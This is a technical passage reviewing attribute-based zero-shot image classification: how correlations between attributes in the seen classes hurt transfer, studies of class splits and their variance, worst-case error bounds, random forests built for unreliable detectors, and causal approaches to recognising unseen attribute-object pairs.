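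But the generator has to learn from the combinations in the seen classes. If every seen class is either both furry and brown or neither, as in the previous section's extreme split, the simplest linear solution assigns half of the difference between the two groups to each attribute. A furry white animal then averages zero on both scores, as does a smooth brown one, so the classifier can only guess between them.

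For AwA2, a linear generator has 86 unknowns per image feature (85 attributes and a constant) but only 40 class averages to fit. For CUB, it has 313 unknowns and 150 averages. Many different generators therefore fit the seen classes equally well but give different predictions for new ones.

The dependence is easiest to see in an early method from *Zero-Shot Learning posed as a Missing Data Problem* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2016). It represents each unseen class's row as a weighted mix of seen classes' rows, and mixes the image features of those seen classes with the same weights. In the small table in the first section, the zebra's row is the sum of the rows for tiger, horse and giant panda. A zebra built this way would get the tiger's stripes but also its orange fur, which the table doesn't include.

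Newer generators also follow the table closely. *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning* compared how similar CUB's classes are to one another in the table, in generated features and in real features. Similarities in the table had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those in the generated features, but only 0.45 with those in the real features.

### Clustered and greedy splits

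In *Generalizability and robustness evaluation of attribute-based zero-shot learning* (2024), Rossi, Fiorentino and colleagues retrained CLSWGAN and two later generative models, TF-VAEGAN and FREE, on new splits of the same size as the standard ones. They name AwA2 as their animal dataset, but they list the image count of the original AwA.

For the clustered split, they added up the distances between each class's row and the rows of all the other classes:

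$$s(c)=\sum_{k}\lVert a^{c}-a^{k}\rVert$$

One split trains on the classes with the smallest totals and tests on the outliers. Its inverse trains on the outliers and tests on the typical classes. The greedy split adds up the values in each class's row and trains on the classes with the highest totals, to avoid cases like testing on zebras when nothing in the training data has stripes. Its inverse trains on the classes with the lowest totals.

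These are CLSWGAN's accuracies (%) with only unseen classes as possible answers:

| Split | AwA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.2 | 57.0 | 58.9 |
| Clustered | 50.8 | 33.8 | 36.3 |
| Clustered, inverse | 42.2 | 52.0 | 36.2 |
| Greedy | 53.8 | 43.8 | 43.5 |
| Greedy, inverse | 56.0 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

Accuracy fell on every new split, with similar drops for the other two models. On AwA2's inverse clustered split, all three scored between 42.2% and 43.3%, although their scores differed by up to 4.9 points on the standard split. Accuracy on the greedy split, which was meant to make training more informative, was no higher here than on its inverse.

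The models could still learn their training classes. When seen classes were also possible answers, CLSWGAN's accuracy on CUB's unseen birds fell from 44.1% on the standard split to 30.4% on the clustered one, while its accuracy on seen birds rose from 58.3% to 62.1%. All these figures are somewhat inflated because, for every experiment, Rossi and colleagues reported results from the training epoch with the best combined score on the test data.

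### Random splits and random seeds

Some change in accuracy is normal whenever the test classes change. To measure it, Rossi and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds on the standard split and then on five random splits, adding the original run to both samples. These are the standard deviations of accuracy:

| Model | AwA2, seeds | AwA2, splits | CUB, seeds | CUB, splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
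| CLSWGAN | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| TF-VAEGAN | 0.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| FREE | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The study doesn't explain how it "normalised" the figures, so their ratios are safer to use than their absolute sizes. The choice of classes mattered up to ten times as much as the seed. But with only six runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one, if the results follow a bell curve.

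*Performance Variability in Zero-Shot Classification* (Molina and Sánchez, 2021) tested two linear compatibility methods, SJE and ESZSL, on a larger sample of 22 random splits. The standard deviation of per-class accuracy was about 9.5 points on AwA2 and between 2.2 and 2.4 on CUB.

These were different models, but the comparison is still useful. CLSWGAN's drop of 23.2 points on CUB's clustered split is about ten of these standard deviations, which a random choice of birds would almost never produce. The 17.4-point drop on AwA2 is less than two standard deviations and could come from choosing ten animals at random.

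Rossi and colleagues also noticed that random splits tended to score higher than the standard one. They suggest that the standard split contains less varied information because someone designed it. A simpler explanation seems to be that random splits allow overlap with ImageNet, which the standard split avoids. ESZSL averaged 71.5% on Molina and Sánchez's random AwA2 splits, compared with the 58.6% that Xian and colleagues found on the standard split. On CUB, where the older split had only one ImageNet class among its 50 unseen birds, the two figures were 53.8% and 53.9%.

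Other work supports this. In video, *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) removed the actions that overlapped with the pretraining data, and accuracy on unseen actions was lower than on ten random splits. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports 88.5% over ten random SUN splits but calls such results inconclusive because of the same kind of overlap. As with the correlation-shift splits, overlap can't explain the drops on the clustered and greedy splits.

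### What one score can show

The standard split allows a fair comparison of two methods on its own test classes, but whether the better method would also win on other classes depends on the dataset. Over the 22 random splits, SJE beat ESZSL by 2.4 points on CUB (paired test, p = 0.000002). On AwA2, ESZSL led by 2.1 points, but the same test gave p = 0.18. A two-point lead on the standard AwA2 split may therefore come from which ten animals were chosen for testing.

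One score is even less useful for predicting accuracy on new classes. With an average of 71.5% and a standard deviation of 9.5 points, accuracy on another ten animal classes could plausibly fall anywhere from the low fifties to about 90%.

*A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) recommends averaging over five splits. This is an improvement, but if scores varied as much between splits as they do on AwA2, the average would still have a standard error of about 4 points. Zhao and colleagues used 300 random splits, which makes this error negligible. Averaging over random splits still would not reveal a weakness that appears only when the new classes differ systematically from the old ones, as they do in CUB's clustered split.

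### What else changes with the split

A lower score on a new split is not necessarily due to correlation shift. At least four things can change at once:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| An attribute is missing from training | No seen class has stripes |
| A correlation differs | All the striped seen animals are orange, and the new one is black and white |
| An attribute looks different | The seen stripes are on fur, and the new ones are on a fish |
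| The test classes are more alike | The new classes have nearly identical rows |

Rossi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of lost information. The first is missing from the attribute table, as when no method can describe a zebra as "striped" because the table lacks that attribute. The second is missing from the training data, as when the table includes "striped" but no method can learn what stripes look like because no seen class has them. Rossi and colleagues attribute the changes between class splits to this second kind, insufficient training data. Correlation shift would also belong to the second kind, although it can occur when every attribute is well represented.

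The inverse clustered split tests on classes near the middle of the table, which tend to have similar attributes. Even perfect attribute detectors would have more trouble telling these classes apart, which may explain part of the drop to 42.2% on AwA2. The clustered split tests on outliers, which should be easier to tell apart, but accuracy on CUB still fell by 23.2 points. That drop more likely comes from poor transfer from seen to unseen birds. However, an unusual bird can have rare attributes, unusual combinations of attributes, or familiar attributes that look odd, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

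The greedy split changes both how common attributes are and how they correlate. For example, if there are four classes, one for each combination of "furry" and "brown", the two attributes have zero correlation. Training on the three classes with the highest attribute totals leaves the class with neither attribute unseen. Among the seen classes, the correlation is then −0.5, and each attribute belongs to two thirds of them.

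The study doesn't report $\Delta_{corr}$ for these splits, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell most where correlations changed most. Anyone could calculate $\Delta_{corr}$ from the class–attribute table without training a model.

Another experiment by Rossi and colleagues shows how much a few training classes can matter. They kept the same five unseen animals and added seen animals five at a time:

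| Seen animals | CLSWGAN | TF-VAEGAN | FREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 76.9% | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| 35 | 72.2% | 69.3% | 67.8% |
| 40 | 88.9% | 81.1% | 78.5% |
| 45 | 97.6% | 96.6% | 96.8% |

The first five extra animals made all three models worse, by up to 17 points. Rossi and colleagues mostly blame a growing bias towards seen classes when adding seen classes lowers accuracy. That bias can't explain the drop here, because the seen animals were not possible answers. The first five may have strengthened a misleading correlation, and the last five may have supplied counterexamples to it or looked like the test animals. This is a guess, because there was only one sequence of additions.

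### Keeping only some of the attributes

Rossi and colleagues also tested correlated attributes more directly, by dropping columns from the table. If $O_i$ is the set of classes with attribute $i$, and $O_{ij}$ the set with both $i$ and $j$, each attribute gets the score

$$m(i)=\sum_{j}\frac{|O_{ij}|}{|O_i|}$$

Their "minimal attribute split" keeps the attributes with the lowest scores, which they describe as the least correlated. The inverse keeps the highest. The division into seen and unseen classes stays the same. These are the accuracies (%) with roughly half the attributes:

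| Model | AwA2, all 85 | 40 lowest | 40 highest | CUB, all 312 | 150 lowest | 150 highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLSWGAN | 68.2 | 64.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| TF-VAEGAN | 63.4 | 60.2 | 55.8 | 61.2 | 54.5 | 58.8 |
| FREE | 63.3 | 58.6 | 55.1 | 61.2 | 52.9 | 58.2 |

On AwA2 the attributes that occur least often with others worked better, and on CUB they worked worse. The order within each dataset was the same for all three models, and it stayed the same with only 20 attributes for AwA2 and 75 for CUB. Random seeds alone are therefore unlikely to have produced it, although Rossi and colleagues explain the inconsistent effects of this split as noise.

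The score may be the problem, because it doesn't measure correlation. In the "furry" and "brown" example, four of the five furry classes among the ten seen classes are brown, so the ratio is 0.8. If the two attributes were unrelated, the ratio would still be 0.5, since half the seen classes are brown. The score sums this ratio over all $j$, so it equals the average number of attributes in the classes that have attribute $i$. A low score therefore means that an attribute belongs to classes with few attributes, whether or not it is correlated with anything.

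Dropping a column from the attribute table also leaves the photographs unchanged. Without "brown", a generator that receives only "furry" will produce the average of the furry training animals, four in five of which are brown. In the two-score example, its output would have an average colour score of 0.45, whereas a furry white animal should have −0.75. Removing one of two correlated attributes can therefore make the model associate the other more strongly with the wrong cue.

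Rossi and colleagues also replaced the columns with principal components, which combine attributes so that the new columns are uncorrelated across all classes. With 40 components on AwA2 and 150 on CUB, accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +3.6 points, with no consistent direction. The new columns can still be correlated among the seen classes, so this doesn't test correlation shift either.

### ZeroDiff++

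*ZeroDiff++*, from February 2026, proposes a way to measure spurious correlation inside a generative model, using the critic. The method compares the average critic score of the training images with that of other images:

$$\Delta^{s}=D(\text{training images})-D(\text{held-out images of seen classes})$$
$$\Delta^{u}=D(\text{training images})-D(\text{images of unseen classes})$$

The critic receives each image together with the row of its class. A large gap means the critic classifies real images outside the training set as fake. In an older model, f-VAEGAN, both gaps grew during training, and grew more with fewer training images.

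The first gap mostly measures memorisation, because held-out images of seen classes have the same rows as the training images, so the attribute correlations are identical in both sets. The second gap includes both memorisation and everything that differs about the unseen classes. Subtracting the first from the second would leave the difference between held-out images of seen classes and images of unseen classes, which is more relevant to transfer.

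The experiments with less data also removed only images. With 10% of the images, AwA2 still has the same 40 seen classes and therefore the same correlation shift. CLSWGAN's accuracy on AwA2 fell from 75.9% with all the images to 68.9% with 30% and 54.0% with 10%. But f-VAEGAN's rose from 75.8% with all the images to 81.2% with 30%, then fell to 73.1% with 10%, so a larger critic gap doesn't always mean worse transfer.

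The new method itself barely changed, with 93.5%, 92.8% and 93.8%. It is based on diffusion, which adds noise to real features and trains a network to remove it. The noise turns each training example into many slightly different ones, which makes memorising them harder. On the full data, it reached 87.7% on CUB and 80.2% on SUN. (For CUB it used 1,024 numbers derived from written descriptions in place of the 312 attributes.)

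Much of its lead on AwA2 comes from adapting to the test images after training. A first classifier predicts labels for the unlabelled test images, and the generator is adjusted until it can reconstruct their features from the rows of the predicted classes. The generator then produces new examples by adding noise to real test features and partly removing it. Without these two steps, accuracy on AwA2 was 85.5%, about the same as the 85.4% of *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning*, which uses no images of unseen classes. On CUB and SUN, the two steps added less than 3 points.

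In the transductive setting, a model learns from unlabelled test images. Zhao and colleagues refined their synthetic classes this way as early as 2016. In tests by Xian and colleagues on the original AwA, it raised one generative method's score from 80.4% to 94.9%, though on the older split.

Adapting to the test images is a sensible response to correlation shift, since they show which attribute combinations occur. But the method as described adapts on images already known to come from unseen classes, and a wildlife camera would not supply images sorted that way.

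The adaptation also depends on the first guesses being mostly right. On the standard AwA2 split, they are right about 85% of the time. *ZeroDiff++* includes no tests on other splits. On the inverse clustered split, the three models of Rossi and colleagues misclassified more than half of the images, so adapting to guesses like theirs could reinforce the errors.

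## How well attributes can identify a class at best

Some errors would remain even if every attribute detector were perfect, because a photograph doesn't always show all the attributes listed for its class. Suppose that tall grass hides the hooves in 30% of zebra photographs. In the small table in the first section, hooves are the only difference between a zebra and a skunk, so these photographs show exactly the attributes of a skunk. The best rule is to answer "zebra" if hooves are visible and "skunk" otherwise. If both animals are equally common, this rule is wrong 15% of the time, and better training can't reduce that error.

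Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, calculate how large this kind of error can be. They assume perfect attribute detectors, which excludes all errors from applying the detectors to new classes, including those caused by correlation shift. They argue that the excluded errors can be arbitrarily large without strong assumptions about the new classes.

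### What the table leaves open

In their analysis, each entry of the class–attribute table is the share of a class's images that show the attribute. The table therefore does not determine the joint distribution of attributes within a class, meaning how often each combination occurs.

Mazzetto and colleagues give an example with two classes and two attributes, where all four entries in the class-attribute table are one half. The same table can fit two different cases. In the first, images of one class show both attributes or neither, while images of the other show exactly one, so counting the attributes always identifies the class. In the second, images of both classes show both attributes or neither, so one can only guess the class.

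If a class-attribute table contains only zeros and ones, every image of a class has the same attributes, so perfect attribute detectors make no errors unless two classes have identical rows, as the horse and the donkey do. The analysis matters for tables of fractions, such as CUB's.

### An example with three attributes

If three attributes each appear in 80% of the photographs of bird species A and 20% of those of an equally common species B, each attribute alone identifies the right species 80% of the time. The situation in CUB is close to this. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that yes-or-no labels for whole species agree with the annotations of individual images in about 82% of cases.

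The obvious rule is a majority vote. Its error depends on how the attributes fail together:

| How the attributes fail | Majority vote | Trusting one attribute | Best rule for this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Independently | 10.4% | 20% | 10.4% |
| Always all three together | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Always in pairs | 30% | 20% | 0% |

The vote is wrong when at least two of the three attributes fail. If failures are independent, exactly two fail in 9.6% of the photographs (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) and all three fail in 0.8% (0.2³). In the last row, each of the three possible pairs fails together in 10% of the photographs. Each attribute still fails 20% of the time, but failures always come in pairs, so the vote is wrong 30% of the time. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues examined the possible failure patterns for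 three classifiers that are each 80% accurate, and found that the vote's accuracy ranged from 70%, as in the last row, to 100%.

The last column shows how much knowing the pattern of failures would help. If the attributes always fail in pairs, the odd one out is right whenever they disagree, and a rule that follows it never makes a mistake. If two attributes never fail at once, the majority is always right. So when two attributes point to species A and one to species B, either species may be correct, and the table doesn't show which.

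A rule that multiplies probabilities, as direct attribute prediction does, treats the failures as independent. Here it gives odds of 4 to 1 for species A. But if the attributes fail in pairs, the bird always belongs to species B.

Relying on a single attribute gives an error of 20% under every pattern. If the attributes always fail together, no rule can do better, because the other two add no information. The lowest error that anyone can guarantee from this table is therefore 20%.

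Adding attributes can make the vote's worst case even worse. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, proves that if $m$ voters ($m$ odd) have an average error of $p$, below one half, a majority vote can have an error of up to

$$2p\left(1-\frac{1}{m+1}\right)$$

This gives an error rate of 30% for three attributes and 39.5% for 85, whereas 85 independent attributes would make almost no errors. Most real cases probably lie well between these extremes. According to *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013), a large group of voters with a within-class correlation of 0.1 between every pair behaves roughly like ten independent voters. Even a weak correlation can therefore remove most of the benefit of having 312 attributes.

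### Computing the worst case

For any table, the lowest error that a rule can guarantee is

$$Q=\max_{p}\Big(1-\sum_{v}\max_{j}\,p(v,j)\Big)$$

Here $v$ is a combination of attributes, $j$ is a class, and $p(v,j)$ is the share of all images that belong to class $j$ and show combination $v$. If these shares are known, the best rule assigns each combination to the class with the largest share. Its accuracy is the sum of these largest shares, and its error is the expression in brackets. The outer maximum is the best rule's largest error over all distributions that agree with the table.

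This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely, but the number of unknowns doubles with each added attribute. Three attributes and two classes give 16 shares to find, while 15 attributes and ten animal classes give 327,680. All 85 of AwA2's attributes would give about 4 × 10²⁶, so Mazzetto and colleagues used at most 15.

With two equally common classes, there is a simple formula. If attribute $i$ occurs at rate $\alpha_i$ in one class and $\beta_i$ in the other, then

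$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\Big(1-\max_i|\alpha_i-\beta_i|\Big)$$

Only the attribute with the largest gap counts. The three attributes above each have a gap of 0.6, which gives 20%, and the zebra's hooves have a gap of 0.7, which gives 15%. With more classes, adding attributes can improve the guarantee, because one yes-or-no attribute isn't enough to tell ten animals apart.

The bound is tight because some rule achieves it. For two classes, that rule relies on the attribute with the largest gap. For more classes, the proof uses rules that choose randomly between classes, with set probabilities for each combination. The expected error is then linear in those probabilities and also in the shares $p(v,j)$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it therefore makes no difference whether one chooses the rule before or after the worst distribution is known. So a single rule, computed from the table alone, has an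 expected error that never exceeds $Q$.

$Q$ is a lower bound on the error that a method can guarantee, so a method's error on real images can be below $Q$. With independent failures, for example, the majority vote has an error of 10.4%, although $Q$ is 20%. $Q$ is also the most error that imperfect descriptions can account for. If a method that uses the same attributes has an error above $Q$, at least the excess must come from its detectors or from how it combines their scores.

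### Predicting the errors of real methods

Mazzetto and colleagues compared $Q$ with the errors of existing methods on the four standard datasets. For each dataset, they chose up to 15 attributes one at a time, always adding the one that lowered $Q$ the most. The methods' errors could be far above $Q$, most probably because the detectors did not transfer perfectly to the unseen classes. On CUB and SUN, the errors roughly followed the downward trend of $Q$ as attributes were added. This is fairly weak evidence that the bound is informative, because almost any method improves when it gets more useful attributes.

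They also generated artificial data from the worst-case distribution and used the same classes for training and testing, so there was nothing to transfer. The methods' errors came close to $Q$. This result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real images are near the worst case.

The bound was more useful for predicting which classes a method would confuse. The two-class formula gives a value for every pair of unseen classes. Mazzetto and colleagues averaged this value over each method's mistakes and divided it by the average for random mistakes. A ratio above 1 means the method's mistakes were concentrated on pairs the table separates poorly. For six methods, the ratio was between 2.96 and 3.87 on AwA2, CUB and SUN, and between 1.20 and 5.09 on aPY, where the method with the lowest ratio was only 16.5% accurate.

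Someone could therefore look at the table before collecting any images and see which new classes need better descriptions. This may not require a worst-case analysis. Classes with similar rows tend to look alike, and every method here picks a class by comparing scores with rows, so the plain distance between two rows might predict the confusions just as well, but the study doesn't test this.

The AwA2 results have a further weakness, because Mazzetto and colleagues rescaled the association strengths in the dataset's table and treated them as probabilities. These strengths measure how closely people associate an attribute with a class, which can differ from how often the attribute is visible in photographs. For example, people strongly associate hooves with zebras, even if grass hides the hooves in the photographs.

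### Human annotations as attribute detectors

An experiment on birds gives some idea of how well yes-or-no attributes identify a class in practice. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on human annotations of 112 attributes in each CUB image, without the image itself. The best one identified 37.5% of test images correctly among all 200 species. Unlike in zero-shot learning, the classifiers had examples of every species, so they could learn which attributes occur together within a species. A class–attribute table lacks this information.

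Systems that use the photographs do much better. Chen and colleagues reached 80.9% on CUB's unseen birds, although choosing among 50 species is easier than choosing among 200. Part of the difference comes from noise in the annotations. Only one person annotated each image, and some annotators marked tail attributes in photographs that showed only the head.

But a numerical score can carry more information than a yes or no, such as how hooked a beak is or how much the whole bird resembles a certain species. A system that uses such scores can exceed a limit calculated for yes-or-no attributes even if it detects those attributes poorly, as linear compatibility does on birds.

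### A random forest for unreliable detectors

Real detectors make mistakes, which add to the limits of the table. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, proposed measuring how often each detector is wrong and accounting for these error rates when building the classifier.

For each unseen class, they trained a random forest on the rows of all the unseen classes to separate that class's row from the others. Each forest averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. A tree sorts an image through a series of tests, each of which compares one attribute score with a threshold.

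With perfect detectors, one tree would be enough. To allow for errors, Jayaraman and Grauman set aside a fifth of the attribute-labelled images and used them to measure how often each detector responds when the attribute is present and when it is absent. If the "grey" detector responds to 60% of grey images, then 60% of the elephant's row goes down the "grey" branch and 40% goes down the other.

The training procedure chooses tests by information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the class. For two equally likely animals, one grey and one not, a perfect "grey" detector gives 1 bit. A detector that responds to 60% of grey images and 10% of others gives 0.21 bits. One that responds to 60% of both gives no information, so the training procedure won't choose it.

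The held-out images also move down the tree, so after a test for "brown", for example, the method estimates the "furry" detector's error rates only from images that took the same branch. The forest can therefore learn how the detectors' outputs depend on each other, at least in the seen classes. If fewer than ten images with the attribute or fewer than ten without it reach a test, the method uses the overall rates instead.

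These are the accuracies (%) on unseen classes. The SUN test used ten randomly chosen scenes:

| Method | AwA | aPY | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 40.5 | 18.1 | 52.5 |
| Forest that assumes perfect detectors | 36.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Forest with overall error rates | 40.0 | 24.3 | 47.5 |
| Forest with error rates for each branch | 41.9 | 24.8 | 56.2 |
| Same, allowing for exceptions to the table | 43.0 | 26.0 | 56.2 |
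| Same, with error rates from the unseen classes | 54.2 | 33.5 | 66.7 |

Measuring the error rates separately for each branch made little difference on aPY but added 8.7 points on SUN. The full method beat direct attribute prediction on all three datasets, and its advantage on AwA grew from 2.5 to about 8 points when the detectors were trained on only 500 images.

The allowance for exceptions covers attributes that a class has but a photograph doesn't show, such as a person's hands. It adds copies of each row with 15% of the ones changed to zeros for AwA and 30% for aPY. For SUN the best share was zero, probably because its attributes describe whole scenes, and a photograph of a mountain nearly always shows something one could climb. Manigrasso and colleagues handle such exceptions image by image, using a learned weight for each attribute and a threshold for treating it as not visible.

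### Whether error rates carry over

The last row of the table tests whether error rates measured on seen classes hold for unseen ones. When Jayaraman and Grauman measured the rates on images of the unseen classes, which a real system would not have, accuracy rose by 7.5 to 11.2 points. The rates from the seen classes were evidently inaccurate for the unseen ones.

The gain probably exaggerates how much the rates themselves differ. The forest measured the rates on the test classes at each branch, so it also learned how the detectors' outputs occur together in those classes.

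Correlation shift is one reason a detector's error rates can change between seen and unseen classes. The simplified detector from the first section outputs "furry" for anything brown. Among the ten seen classes, it outputs "furry" for 80% of the furry ones and 20% of the smooth ones, so it looks fairly good. Among the six unseen classes, it does so for a third of the furry ones and two thirds of the smooth ones. A forest built with the seen rates would rely on this detector for the unseen classes, where its output is misleading.

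Error rates for each combination of attributes should transfer to new classes better than the average error rate in training. In the two-score simulation, the ordinary detector's accuracy on examples whose fur and colour labels disagree is 64.9% at every correlation. For a new class that is furry and white, this figure would be a better estimate than the training average of 80.1%.

Jayaraman and Grauman tried something similar by concentrating on held-out images from the seen classes whose attribute rows were most like those of the unseen classes, but it made almost no difference. With only 40 seen animals and 85 attributes, there may have been few classes similar enough to help. They left estimating error rates for new attribute combinations to future work.

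Other studies also find that error rates depend on the classes. In *How to Transfer?* (2016), detectors trained on a small group of related classes missed more cases of an attribute than detectors trained on a broad range, but their positive detections were more often correct. *Interpretable Few-shot Learning with Online Attribute Selection* (2022) reports that its attribute detectors were about 80% accurate on new classes. On aPY, however, their accuracy differed by 20 points between present and absent attributes. The paper suggests that the new classes were too weakly related to the training classes. Another likely cause is that most attributes are absent from any given image, which favours detectors that usually predict absence.

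## Unseen pairings of a known attribute and a known object

A model can tie an attribute to an object as easily as it ties "furry" to "brown". A system that has seen sliced bread and whole apples may still fail to recognize a sliced apple, because its "sliced" detector learned partly from the texture of bread. Researchers call the task of recognizing such unseen pairings compositional zero-shot learning. Each image has one attribute label and one object label. Every attribute and every object occurs in training, but some pairings do not.

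### Attributes as operators

Nagarajan and Grauman (2018), in *Attributes as Operators*, gave an early statement of the problem. They point out that one can picture a dog with no particular attribute, but not "fluffy" with no particular object. Their model therefore represents an object as a vector $o$ of 300 numbers and an attribute as a matrix $M_a$ that transforms it:

$$g(a,o)=M_a\,o$$

A network maps the image into the same space, and the nearest attribute-object pair is the prediction. The attribute's matrix multiplies the object's vector, so "fluffy" can change a dog and a pillow in different ways.

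Each of Nagarajan and Grauman's matrices has 90,000 entries, but in one of their datasets an attribute occurs with only about eleven objects in training. They added several constraints to make up for the small number of pairings. One requires that a classifier be able to recover both the attribute and the object from the combined vector. Another requires that the order of two attributes make no difference, so that a sliced ripe banana equals a ripe sliced banana.

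They used two datasets. MIT-States covers 245 everyday objects and 115 attributes, such as "mossy" and "deflated", and UT-Zappos covers 12 types of shoe in 16 materials. These are the accuracies (%) on images of unseen pairs, first with only unseen pairs as possible answers and then with seen pairs allowed too:

| Method | MIT-States, unseen only | MIT-States, both | UT-Zappos, unseen only | UT-Zappos, both |
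|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attribute and object classifiers | 13.9 | 2.8 | 49.9 | 4.8 |
| Label embedding | 14.8 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 9.4 |
| Attributes as operators | 12.0 | 11.4 | 33.2 | 23.4 |

The separate classifiers labeled half of the shoes correctly when they could choose only unseen pairs, but fewer than one in twenty when they could also choose seen pairs. The operator model lost much less accuracy, though the matrices may not be the reason. Without any of its constraints, it scored 2.1% on MIT-States when it could choose both kinds of pair. This was below label embedding, which places images and pair names in a common space without the matrices. Adding only the constraint that a classifier must recover both the attribute and the object raised the score to 9.5%.

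### Closed-world and open-world tests

Nagarajan and Grauman considered it misleading to test only on unseen pairs. For example, "young" occurred in only one unseen pair, "young iguana", and every iguana in the test was young, so a model that recognized iguanas would get those images right even if it ignored age.

They called this the closed-world test, and the one with both kinds of pair the open-world test. The names have since moved. Mancini, Naeem and colleagues (2021), in *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, allowed every combination of an attribute and an object, including impossible ones, and found that all the methods they tried got much worse. *CAMS* (2025) sets out the terms now in use:

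| Possible answers | Name in 2018 | Name now | Number in MIT-States now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen test pairs only | Closed world | Traditional | 400 |
| Seen pairs and unseen test pairs | Open world | Closed world | 1,662 |
| Every attribute with every object | – | Open world | 28,175 |

Recent studies also add a constant to the scores of all unseen pairs to offset the bias towards seen pairs. They vary the constant, plot accuracy on seen pairs against accuracy on unseen pairs, and report the area under the curve and the best unseen accuracy at any value of the constant. In the closed-world test, this best unseen accuracy is in effect the result of the traditional test, since a large enough constant rules out every seen pair.

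### Which intervention caused the image?

Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues (2020) use swans to illustrate the source of the correlation in *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition*. European swans are white and Australian ones are black, so "white" and "swan" go together in pictures collected in Europe. This correlation reflects where the pictures came from and doesn't hold in Australia.

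In their causal graph, the attribute produces one set of core features, $\phi_a$ (what whiteness looks like), and the object produces another, $\phi_o$ (what a swan looks like). The two sets together produce the image $x$. The attribute and the object are correlated only because of how people collected the data.

An intervention, in causal theory, sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it. A picture of a purple cauliflower is what results from setting the attribute to "purple" and the object to "cauliflower", however rarely the two occur together. Recognition then means finding the intervention that most probably produced the image:

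$$(\hat a,\hat o)=\arg\max_{a,o}\;p^{do(A=a,\,O=o)}(x)=\arg\max_{a,o}\;p(x\mid a,o)$$

The second step is valid because, in this graph, the collection process affects the image only through the two labels. It would fail if the photos also showed the white swans on European lakes and the black ones on Australian lakes.

An ordinary classifier estimates $p(a,o\mid x)$ instead, which is proportional to $p(x\mid a,o)\,p(a,o)$. The factor $p(a,o)$ is the pair's frequency in training, which is zero for an unseen pair. Dropping this factor changes the estimates even for familiar combinations. For the blurry brown animal in the first section, the estimate for fur falls from 57% to 25%, and the answer changes to "smooth".

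The causal view therefore relies on the same assumption as target shift: the frequencies change, but the appearance of each combination doesn't. It still needs an estimate of $p(x\mid a,o)$ for pairs that no training image shows. Atzmon and colleagues build one from parts and choose the pair with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\lVert\hat\phi_a-h_a\rVert^2}{\sigma_a^2}+\frac{\lVert\hat\phi_o-h_o\rVert^2}{\sigma_o^2}+\frac{\lVert x-g(h_a,h_o)\rVert^2}{\sigma_x^2}$$

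Here $\hat\phi_a$ and $\hat\phi_o$ are a network's estimates of the core features from the image, and $h_a$ and $h_o$ are learned prototypes of the attribute and the object. The function $g$ predicts the image features of the pair from the two prototypes, and the variances $\sigma^2$ set the weight of each term. The model can learn the prototype for "purple" from aubergines and the prototype for "cauliflower" from white cauliflowers.

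### Four independence terms

For this to work, the estimate of "white" must not contain traces of "cauliflower". The causal graph implies four conditions on the core features, and the training loss penalises violations of each:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\hat\phi_a \perp O \mid A$ | Among white things, the attribute features don't depend on the object label |
| $\hat\phi_a \perp \hat\phi_o \mid A$ | Among white things, the attribute features don't depend on the object features |
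| $\hat\phi_o \perp A \mid O$ | Among cauliflowers, the object features don't depend on the attribute label |
| $\hat\phi_a \perp \hat\phi_o \mid O$ | Among cauliflowers, the two sets of features are unrelated |

All four hold one label fixed, as the conditional method of Funke and colleagues does, so they avoid overcorrection.

Atzmon and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which needs no adversary. With the right settings and enough data, HSIC is zero only if two sets of numbers are fully independent. They chose the linear version, which has no extra settings to tune. It sums the squared covariances between every number in one set and every number in the other, so it detects only linear relationships. For the first condition, it is zero whenever the average "white" features are the same for every object, even if their spread differs.

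### Coloured shapes and shoes

The controlled test used computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, with 7,500 images of each of the 24 pairs. Size, material, position and lighting varied at random. With half of the pairs unseen and all 24 as possible answers, the accuracies were:

| Method | Unseen pairs | Seen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 19% | 85% |
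| Separate classifiers with independence terms | 38% | 82% |
| Label embedding | 26% | 86% |
| Attributes as operators | 46% | 68% |
| Causal model | 47% | 84% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that the independence terms help, because they differ only in those terms. Accuracy doubled on unseen pairs and fell by about 2 points on seen ones. The four terms seem to be largely redundant, though. In an ablation on one split, the causal model scored 38.0% on unseen pairs without any of them and 53.3% with all four. It scored 53.0% with only the two that use labels and 52.8% with only the two that compare features with features.

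The causal model's accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 77.7% to 22.8% as the share of unseen pairs rose from 20% to 70%. At 70%, training includes only about one pair per colour. If every purple object in training is a cube, comparing purple objects can't separate the colour from the shape.

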